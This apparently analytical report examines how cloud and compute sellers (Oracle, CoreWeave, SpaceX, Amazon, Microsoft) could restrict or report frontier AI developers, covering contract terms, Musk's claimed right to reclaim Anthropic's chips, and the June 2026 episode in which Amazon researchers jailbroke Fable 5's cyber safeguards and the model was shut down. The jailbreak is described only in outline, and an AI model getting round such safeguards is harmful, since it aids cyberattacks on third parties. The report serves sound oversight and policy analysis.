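That does not apply to OpenAI. The contracts that customers renewed or took over had run their full length, so Oracle broke no agreement. The four-year-old chips also come from a time when clusters were much smaller. Many companies can use a few thousand of them, but hardly any could use all the capacity at Abilene.

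### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investors showed in October how closely they tie these sellers to OpenAI. On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below the roughly $70 billion that had circulated a few weeks earlier. The stated reason for the gap was that investors had raised OpenAI's figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners. CoreWeave's shares still fell 8% that day and Oracle's 6%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Investors would probably react much more strongly if a seller announced that it had cut OpenAI off.

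Lenders had become more cautious about Oracle too. In February 2026 Oracle raised $30 billion within days of announcing a financing plan, and investors wanted to buy much more than it was selling. But in July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above junk. By mid-November, insuring $100 million of Oracle's debt against default cost about $3 million a year, up from less than $600,000 twelve months earlier. These figures come from Dubitsky's *AI Patient Zero* (2026). Dubitsky is openly pessimistic about Oracle and argues that even the lower rating is far too generous.

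In June Oracle said it did not expect to issue more debt in 2026. In November it raised another $20 billion, partly through debt, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). On November 20 Oracle said it had secured all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract and that any reports to the contrary were wrong. It does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027.

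If Oracle is right about its funding, it no longer has to worry that enforcing a condition against OpenAI would deter future lenders. But it still needs OpenAI's payments to repay what it has borrowed. Oracle is also unlikely to start a dispute with its largest customer while it is having to deny funding problems in public.

A longer slump would hurt some sellers more than others. Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler sees little near-term risk to the large cloud companies' contracts. He thinks companies that mainly rent out computing power could be more exposed if shortages ease, because they rely on expensive financing and continued demand (EconoTimes, *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers*, 2026). In a glut, these rental companies would have the fewest buyers waiting and the most debt to repay, so they would be the least able to refuse a customer.

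A slump could also make sellers more willing to refuse a developer. Investors who worry about concentration may press sellers to find more customers, and each additional customer makes it easier to lose one. A seller would also have a reason to cut off a developer that stopped paying, though the developer could regain access by paying, without changing how it trains its models.

### What sellers ask of their customers

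If competition and debt make sellers lenient, newer and more indebted sellers should set fewer conditions in their contracts. The published terms are only a partial test of this.

The established sellers set few conditions related to AI safety. In 2025, the standard acceptable-use policies of Amazon, Microsoft and Google banned illegal activity, spam, malware and attacks on other people's systems. The policies did not restrict the training of powerful models or require customers to test the models they trained.

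The same companies kept broad powers to stop serving a customer. Under its standard agreement, Amazon could suspend an account immediately upon notice if the customer's activity posed a security risk or might expose Amazon to liability, and could end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. Google normally gave customers 24 hours to correct a violation before suspending them. A hyperscaler could therefore have dropped a small AI company under its standard terms, but it had not told that company what safety precautions it expected.

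CoreWeave also has an acceptable-use policy, which takes effect under its *Terms of Service* when a customer creates an account. Its negotiated contracts with OpenAI and Meta include such a policy too, so CoreWeave kept some usage rules despite needing their business. The rules may still be less strict for OpenAI than for a small customer.

The policy in CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI is "in the form attached" to the contract, which may favour OpenAI as a large customer. A seller can usually rewrite its public policy, and its small customers have to accept the new version or leave. The attached version suggests that CoreWeave would need OpenAI's consent to add a rule on safety testing, unless another clause allows it to make changes.

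Large customers also set conditions for the seller. According to its annual report, CoreWeave used only Nvidia GPUs because its customers' contracts required it to. Developers that can dictate which chips a seller uses can probably also resist a safety condition they dislike.

The prediction that newer sellers ask for less therefore has little support so far, but it has not had a fair test. The hyperscalers' standard terms did not require safety testing, so newer sellers could not ask for less on that point. Frontier developers also negotiate their own contracts, most of which are secret. Oracle does not name OpenAI when it reports its contracted revenue, and CoreWeave has published its contracts with OpenAI and Meta with parts blacked out. Undisclosed clauses could add safety conditions to the standard terms or waive existing ones.

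### The hyperscalers' own safety policies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have each published a policy on dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The versions published by 2025 covered models the companies built themselves, but did not require cloud customers to run the same tests on models they trained on rented chips. Amazon could therefore delay one of its own models as too dangerous and still rent Anthropic the chips to train a similar one, unless their contract provided otherwise.

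Microsoft's joint review board with OpenAI went somewhat further, but such a board would not reach a customer that only rented chips.

A neocloud that builds no frontier models does not need a policy of this kind, so the lack of one is not evidence that competition has lowered its standards. But the hyperscalers employ people who know how to test models for dangerous capabilities, so they could test their largest customers' models more easily than Oracle or CoreWeave could. However, a developer might object to a competitor examining its unfinished model.

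### Competition can improve security

Developers strongly want to protect their models from theft, because a stolen model could give a competitor the benefit of training that cost billions. They can take their business to a more secure seller, so competition should raise security standards, even if it makes sellers more lenient about what their customers train.

CoreWeave's contract with Meta fits this pattern. The first document CoreWeave attached to it is a set of security standards, and several documents on data protection and privacy come next. Small customers may also benefit if CoreWeave applies the same protections across its sites.

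Customer demand may still produce too little security. If criminals or a foreign government stole a model and used it for cyberattacks, much of the harm would fall on people outside the contract. A developer has no commercial reason to pay for more protection than its own losses from the theft would justify.

Strong protection for the customer can also make it harder for the seller to check what the customer is doing. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave is for a "bare metal" service, in which the customer gets whole machines without the layer of software that the seller usually runs on them. CoreWeave can still measure power use and network traffic, but it probably sees less of what happens inside the machines than a seller that runs such software. Developers value that privacy, so sellers have a commercial reason to offer it. A regulator that relied on sellers' records would therefore have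 less information.

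## SpaceX's lease to Anthropic and the right to take the computers back

In May 2026 SpaceX rented a whole data center to Anthropic. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that his company could take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The other sellers' published terms do not include this condition.

### The deal

The data center is Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity. Anthropic needed the capacity urgently. It had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Customers had been complaining about its usage limits.

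SpaceX had chips to spare. Its AI business, xAI, had built Colossus 1 to train its model, Grok, but had since moved that work to the larger Colossus 2. Axios cites a report in The Information that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' potential. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of network delays and mismatched chips. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and a large customer would help convince investors that it had a cloud business.

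SpaceX disclosed on May 20 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By June the lease included part of Colossus 2 and covered about 325,000 GPUs. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic would use the chips mainly to run its Claude models for subscribers. Losing them would therefore have disrupted Anthropic's service more than its training.

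### Musk's condition

Three months before the deal, Musk had called Anthropic "evil". In posts collected in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), Musk wrote that he had since spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they ensure that Claude is good for humanity. He was impressed, and after that he was willing to lease them Colossus 1. He wrote that SpaceX would supply AI companies that took the right steps, but that it reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity".

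If Musk's account is accurate, SpaceX questioned a frontier developer about its precautions before agreeing to supply it, roughly as a seller would under the proposals for voluntary checks. But Musk did not publish his questions or Anthropic's answers. He also did not define harm to humanity, name anyone else who would assess it, or offer Anthropic a way to appeal. Willison presumed that Musk would decide for himself and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

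As Musk worded it, the condition would also let SpaceX act only once Anthropic's AI was already doing harm, whereas checks on training runs are meant to allow action before a dangerous model exists.

### Is the condition in the contract?

The companies' press release did not mention the condition, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract did. Both companies later described the lease in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share offerings. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two descriptions. The terms it quotes cover the fee, the lease's length and the notice period, but not harm to humanity.

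The contract could still contain such a clause, because SpaceX did not file the text. On May 29 SEC staff asked whether the company had considered filing it. SpaceX replied that the lease was an ordinary business contract on which it did not substantially depend. It said that if the lease ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice without adverse consequences under the contract.

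Musk may therefore have been referring to an unpublished clause, or he may have meant the notice period. Once the contract allows SpaceX to give notice, it can end the lease on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. A harm clause would help SpaceX only if it wanted to act before then or in less than 90 days.

### The notice period

On May 28 Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel after that on 90 days' notice. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he added that SpaceX had asked for the short lease and might need the computers back "if compute gets super tight". This was the second reason he had given within a month for taking them back, and it was unrelated to safety.

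In its final prospectus of June 12, SpaceX described an initial period of three months, followed by the right to leave on 90 days' notice. These add up to about 180 days, which may be where Musk got his figure, although in his version the notice period starts only after the 180 days.

The lease has since grown. In September, Reuters saw a draft filing in which Anthropic put its maximum payments at $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). By late October the maximum was $120.5 billion. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

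The companies also postponed the date at which either can leave. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on the first of what are now two agreements, or before March 2027 on the second. SpaceX could get its computers back this way in early April at the earliest under the first agreement, and at the end of May under the second. In early December 2026, SpaceX has no published right to end the lease, and could do so without breaking the contract only if Anthropic breached it or an unpublished clause allowed it. SpaceX had asked for flexibility in May and gave some of it up within six months as the lease grew.

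### Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Anthropic's other large suppliers have much longer contracts. The table gives their terms from Anthropic's S-1 (the registration statement for its share offering), as amended on November 2, 2026, and as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

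| Seller | Anthropic's spending | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google does not fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon does not fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach that Microsoft does not fix; it can also cancel any part Microsoft has not delivered |
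| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January or March 2027 |

Anthropic owes the three minimums, $276.2 billion in all, whether or not it uses the chips. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference.

The published accounts of these three contracts describe when Anthropic can leave, but not when a seller may suspend or end service, or what counts as a serious breach. Those terms determine how much money a seller would lose by refusing service. If Amazon's contract with Anthropic allows suspension over a security risk, as its standard terms do, Amazon could switch off a dangerous project without breaching the contract. Otherwise, switching off the chips could free Anthropic from the contract, and Amazon would lose whatever remained of the $110 billion.

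Google and Amazon also profit if Anthropic grows. In spring 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Amazon about $5 billion. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, which Anthropic can draw in $5 billion installments as it reaches computing-capacity milestones under its contracts with Amazon. If Amazon withheld chips, it might also delay its own investment.

SpaceX will therefore have the clearest known right to stop supplying Anthropic, although it is the newest of the four sellers. This is surprising because newcomers are eager for their first large customers and so would seem to be in the weakest position to refuse. But SpaceX, unlike most newcomers, had another use for the chips. A neocloud that builds no models of its own would have little reason to ask for a short lease, and its lenders would probably object to one.

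### How scarce computing power was in 2026

SpaceX told the SEC that a shortage of computing power for frontier AI would make Anthropic easy to replace as a customer. If so, SpaceX would lose little money by refusing Anthropic. But SpaceX had a reason to exaggerate, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic, and its own chips were not fully in use in May despite the shortage.

Later events support the claim better. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that on June 5 Google agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. Reflection AI, another developer, also signed a lease. In late November Musk said that Google wanted more (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). If even Google, the largest owner of AI chips, is renting from a competitor, large clusters must be hard to find at short notice.

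In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments. This cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

Anthropic did not name the supplier, but much of this was probably SpaceX. SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its revenue that quarter, or about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

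A seller that may lose its customer in a few months would want extra payment for that risk in any market, so a higher price for short contracts does not prove a shortage. Anthropic also did not say how large the price difference was.

The two SpaceX leases allow a rough comparison. Taking 730 hours in a month, the June terms work out as follows:

Anthropic: $1.25 billion / (325,000 × 730) ≈ $5.30 per GPU-hour

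Google: $920 million / (110,000 × 730) ≈ $11.50 per GPU-hour

A few weeks later, Google agreed to pay more than twice as much per chip. The higher price could reflect a tightening market, but it could also reflect better hardware, since Colossus 1 contains many older chips. Oracle's 20% higher renewal prices are better evidence of scarcity.

### What scarcity let SpaceX demand

Anthropic already had contracts with all three hyperscalers when it turned to SpaceX, but it wanted 300 megawatts within a month. Perhaps no other seller had a site of that size available. If so, SpaceX had no competitor for this order, however many companies were renting out chips.

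SpaceX used its position to get a short lease, and Anthropic agreed to rent from a competitor. In November, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if supply tightened, SpaceX could cancel the lease and offer Anthropic a new one at two or three times the price, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). He said Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. Musk replied that the contract carried risk for both companies, because SpaceX would earn less if computing power became plentiful and cheap.

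Palihapitiya probably overstates SpaceX's power. Double the full October rate would be $6.2 billion a month, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue of $5.7 billion in the third quarter. Unless its revenue had grown a great deal by the time the price doubled, Anthropic would have to give up some of the chips and ration its service. A safety condition would cost Anthropic much less than a doubled price. Anthropic would probably have agreed if SpaceX had insisted on, say, an outside test of each new Claude model, though no such demand is public.

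SpaceX's bargaining power should be greatest in the first half of 2027, because it will be able to give notice from January and much of Anthropic's replacement capacity will arrive later. Anthropic has signed $213.8 billion of agreements that either depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or can still be terminated, and it expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. Through a program it calls Anthropic Direct, it is also leasing chips for data centers that partners will run for it alone. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the program is meant to reduce Anthropic's dependence on suppliers that also compete with it. Anthropic had warned investors that such suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs".

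SpaceX depends on Anthropic too. If its other revenue stays near the third-quarter level, Anthropic's full payments will make up between two-fifths and half of SpaceX's total revenue. SpaceX could replace that income if other buyers were still waiting, but the fall in AI shares in November is a reason to doubt that there will always be buyers waiting. Ending the lease in a weak market would be a serious financial risk, whatever SpaceX thought of Claude.

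### Safety or a need for chips

There are reasons to take Musk's condition seriously. He has warned about dangerous AI for many years, and he said he met Anthropic's staff before agreeing to the lease. He also said publicly that SpaceX might end the lease, so the company risks embarrassment if it later ignores obvious harm. SpaceX has other large businesses, so losing a customer would not ruin it, though it might ruin a neocloud.

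However, SpaceX had strong commercial reasons to lease out Colossus 1, regardless of what Musk thought of Anthropic's staff. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, and *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Musk conceded in July that Anthropic was ahead. Taking back the chips would hurt the leading developer and give SpaceX more capacity for Grok. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reports that Musk promised that month not to sabotage Anthropic, but Anthropic has only his promise unless the contract contains further protections.

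Gene Munster, an investor quoted by Roytburg, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and attributed the remaining risk mainly to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

In November Musk mocked Anthropic's fears about AI and warned that the company could create the superintelligence it was afraid of, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). SpaceX kept supplying Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that the condition has no practical force, because the remark may not have been serious and the contract did not yet allow SpaceX to give notice. But SpaceX had also expanded the lease in October, which it probably would not have done if it thought Claude was close to harming humanity.

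If SpaceX ends the lease in 2027, outsiders may struggle to tell why. It doesn't have to give a reason, and Musk could cite harm to humanity even if SpaceX wanted the chips for Grok. A claim of harm would be more believable if SpaceX published its evidence, held Grok to the same standard, and rented the chips to someone else or left them idle instead of using them to train its own models.

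## Amazon's warning to the US government about Anthropic's Fable 5

In June 2026, a month after Musk claimed a right to take SpaceX's chips back from Anthropic, another of Anthropic's compute sellers, Amazon, told senior US officials that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. Within about a day, Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone.

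### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both are the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organisations and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest account of what followed, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's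 models.

This account of the calls comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon, and other unnamed sources describe the calls differently. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report, and at least five other companies had also called by Friday morning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

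On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The source said the government cited a national security threat but gave no details.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both models unless the government approved. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

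### What each side said

Amazon has said very little on the record. Its spokesperson said that for a leading cloud provider it is "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that Amazon does not share the details.

Anthropic disputed the finding, saying that the flaws Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's tests were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports further tests in which even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she is not entirely independent.

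David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's main public account. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied the company had refused. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release. A week after the order, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

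Amazon's warning was probably not the only cause of the order. Officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that it had given a foreign company access to Mythos. The White House said the company had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

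Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to an unnamed source quoted in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. On the day of the release, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced progress towards a much broader jailbreak (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). Jassy was therefore speaking to officials who already distrusted Anthropic, and they might not have acted on the same warning about another developer.

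### How access returned

Talks in Washington reached an impasse on June 16. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1, nearly three weeks after the shutdown, and said that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry would follow as quickly as possible.

The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised the government more early access to powerful models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. No compute seller is known to have won comparable concessions from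 a frontier developer by threatening to withhold chips.

### Reporting instead of refusing

Amazon kept supplying Anthropic with computing power after reporting it to the government, and there is no report that it limited that supply for training or hosting. Fable 5 disappeared from AWS because Anthropic withdrew it everywhere, and the order did not affect the chips Anthropic was renting for other work.

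Amazon also didn't need to be a compute seller to find the jailbreak, because the model it tested was already on public sale. The proposals for record keeping and verification, by contrast, rely on data that only the seller holds. Being a large cloud provider probably gave Amazon easier access to officials and more credibility with them. But the episode is weak evidence that a seller would report a secret training run, which few outsiders could notice.

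Reporting a concern to the government avoids the main weakness of refusing to sell a model, which is that customers can buy it elsewhere. If Amazon had stopped offering Fable 5 on Bedrock, its platform for selling AI models, it would have lost sales, and business customers could still have bought the model from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself. The government's order applied to Anthropic, so Google and Microsoft also lost the model, and Anthropic could not get around the order by changing sellers.

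Suppose three cloud companies offer a model, and each has an independent 30% chance of acting on a worry about it. If they can only refuse to host it, the chance that all three refuse is 0.3³, or about 3%. If they can report it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Even if the government acts on only half of such warnings, the model has a 33% chance of going offline. With five companies, the chance that all refuse falls to 0.2%, while the chance of at least one report rises to 83%. Having more competitors therefore makes a complete refusal less likely and a warning more likely, unless each company leaves the reporting to the others.

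The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each of five sellers has a 5% chance of raising one, the government has a 23% chance of receiving at least one. Reporting therefore works well only if officials can tell a serious finding from a minor one. In June they had no agreed scale for judging jailbreaks and took about a day to act.

Officials may also have lacked the legal power to issue the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", because export-control law was not designed for models that people use over the internet. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, argues that the United States now has a licensing regime for frontier AI but does not want to admit it. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set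 out in law. Such a process might also encourage sellers to report problems, since a seller that expects officials to overreact may keep quiet.

A seller that reports a customer to the government risks losing its next contract. Amazon had some protection because Anthropic was already committed to it until 2036. A neocloud hoping for its first large contract would have more to fear. It also could not count on its report staying secret, since the press named Amazon within two days of Jassy's calls.

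### Amazon's conflicting interests

Amazon stood to lose from Fable 5's removal in some of its roles and to gain in others.

| Amazon's role | What was at stake | Likely effect of removing Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute seller | At least $110 billion in contracts, plus sales of Claude on Bedrock | Loss |
| Anthropic's investor | A stake worth $74 billion on paper in spring 2026 | Loss |
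| OpenAI's investor and compute seller | An investment of up to $50 billion, plus cloud contracts | Gain |
| Maker of its own AI models | Sales to customers who might otherwise choose Claude | Gain |

The $74 billion figure comes from an April filing described in Fortune (2026) and assumes that Anthropic was worth $380 billion. By June investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so Amazon's stake was probably worth well over $100 billion. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value would then have cost Amazon more than $10 billion on paper. Even if Amazon had already invested the full $50 billion in OpenAI, that stake would have had to rise by more than 20% to offset the loss. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made June a bad time for its investors to damage the company.

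Amazon does not seem to have suffered much. According to Fortune (2026), it reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income for the quarter that included the shutdown, mainly from its investments in Anthropic.

### A responsible warning or a rival's move?

Amazon's defenders can point to its reported conduct as well as its investments. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Jassy spoke about all developers' models, not only Anthropic's. Other companies also contacted officials, and the government may have asked for Amazon's opinion in the first place. After the order, Amazon stayed out of the negotiations. Anthropic built a new filter in response to the report and later thanked the researchers and industry partners it had worked with. It did not accuse Amazon of bad faith.

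There are also reasons for suspicion. Jassy went to the government within two days of the release, which left Anthropic very little time to respond. Herrera and Nolan think he almost certainly knew how tense relations between Anthropic and the administration were, though it is unclear whether he expected export controls. Only Anthropic had to withdraw its models, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. People familiar with Amazon said Jassy raised the matter in passing on a call about something else, but they might want to make the company look good.

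It seems more likely that Amazon was acting responsibly, mainly because it had invested so much money in Anthropic. But Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's warning, even if sincere, exaggerated the danger, or that officials read too much into it.

Several records could help settle the question:

- Amazon's message to Anthropic about the jailbreak would show how long Anthropic had to fix it before Jassy spoke to officials.
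- Notes of Jassy's call with Bessent would show whether he asked for a recall or only passed on a concern.
- A written request from the government, if there was one, would show that Amazon had not volunteered its opinion.
- Amazon's test results for OpenAI's models and its own would show whether it held them to the same standard. If it found similar weaknesses there and kept quiet about them, that would be strong evidence that it acted as a rival.

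Amazon has published none of these. Its future behaviour may be just as informative, especially if its researchers find a serious flaw in an OpenAI model.

### What developers have let sellers see since

After the shutdown, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI developers might become less open with the government. Developers could also become more guarded with the companies that sell them compute, for example by insisting on stricter confidentiality clauses or giving those companies new models later.

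Anthropic's public response was to cooperate with Amazon. It reviewed the report with Amazon and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would take into account how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how hard it is to discover. Anthropic also invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks for Fable 5.

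A common severity scale would make it harder for a seller to present a minor finding as an emergency or for a developer to dismiss a serious one. But the companies drafting it have a commercial interest in how strict it is, since most of them build or sell the models it would apply to.

No developer is publicly known to have restricted what its compute sellers can see or report because of the June episode, but most of the contracts are secret, so this is weak evidence that none has. A developer can do little to stop a seller from testing a model that anyone can buy. It has far more control over what a seller learns about an unfinished model, so new restrictions there would do the most to prevent a warning.

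## Two customers that were cut off: Parler in 2021 and an Israeli military unit in 2025

Amazon reported its worry about Anthropic's model but kept renting chips to Anthropic. Hyperscalers have treated some other customers more harshly. In January 2021 AWS stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud services from Unit 8200, the Israeli military's main signals intelligence unit. Neither customer was training a frontier model, but both could look for another seller, so the cases give some idea of what a refusal achieves in a competitive market.

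### Amazon and Parler

Parler reportedly had 15 million accounts and did little to moderate them. AWS told it several times that users' posts broke AWS's acceptable-use policy, according to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* on Eric Goldman's blog. Parler did not deny this, but said it was working on the problem.

On January 6, 2021, Trump supporters attacked the US Capitol. Public pressure then built until Amazon invoked its policy, according to a commentary on JD Supra. Amazon gave Parler about a day's notice and suspended its account late on January 10. In a court filing, Parler (2021) accused Amazon of evading a 30-day notice requirement and put the word "suspension" in quotation marks. The difference between suspension and termination matters because a seller that may suspend an account immediately does not have to wait out the notice period for ending a contract.

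Parler sued the next day, alleging that Amazon had breached their contract and planned to help Parler's competitor Twitter. On January 21, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to make Amazon restore the service (*Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021). Judge Barbara Rothstein rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured "obligating AWS to host the kind of abusive, violent content at issue", as quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler's request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*. Parler later dropped the federal case, according to the docket on Justia (2021).

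The ruling was only preliminary, but an offline customer needs a remedy within days, and Parler did not get one. A frontier developer might do better against a hyperscaler because it would have a negotiated contract and could argue that the seller wanted to hold back a rival to its own AI models.

Parler first reappeared as a bare-bones page that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021). Parler had expected to be back by the end of January, but the site did not return until February 15, 36 days after it went down. Its new host was SkySilk, a Los Angeles cloud company whose chief executive said it did not condone hate but "advocates the right to private judgment", according to *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk* (Turton, 2021). *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web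 host* (SiliconANGLE, 2021) reported that older posts were missing.

Parler told the court that Amazon's decision had made other hosts wary of taking it on, according to Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*. If that is true, sellers were not deciding independently, because one refusal made others more likely. Even so, Parler needed only one willing company, and it found SkySilk, which Data Center Dynamics describes as a small provider.

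When Parler came back online, it promised to remove content that incites violence, according to WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host*. Amazon's warnings had not achieved that. Apple and Google, which had removed Parler's app from their stores, may have had more influence over the new rules than Amazon did, because Parler had replaced Amazon by then but still needed the app stores.

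### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2022. Intelligence sources said the unit lacked the infrastructure to store an entire population's calls. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed the arrangement on August 6.

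Microsoft had already examined its work for the Israeli military. In May, after interviewing dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms of service. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis from a human rights institute, attributes this partly to the best-informed employees, who were in Israel, telling the reviewers the least.

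After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The lawyers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but did not open anything the unit had stored. These records showed that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the newspaper's account. Microsoft's president acknowledged in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. A compute seller investigating a training run would probably also need someone else to tell it what the model was for.

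On September 25 Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions, citing its standard terms, which ban mass surveillance of civilians. It kept providing the ministry with other services, and critics quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained that "the vast majority" of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military was intact.

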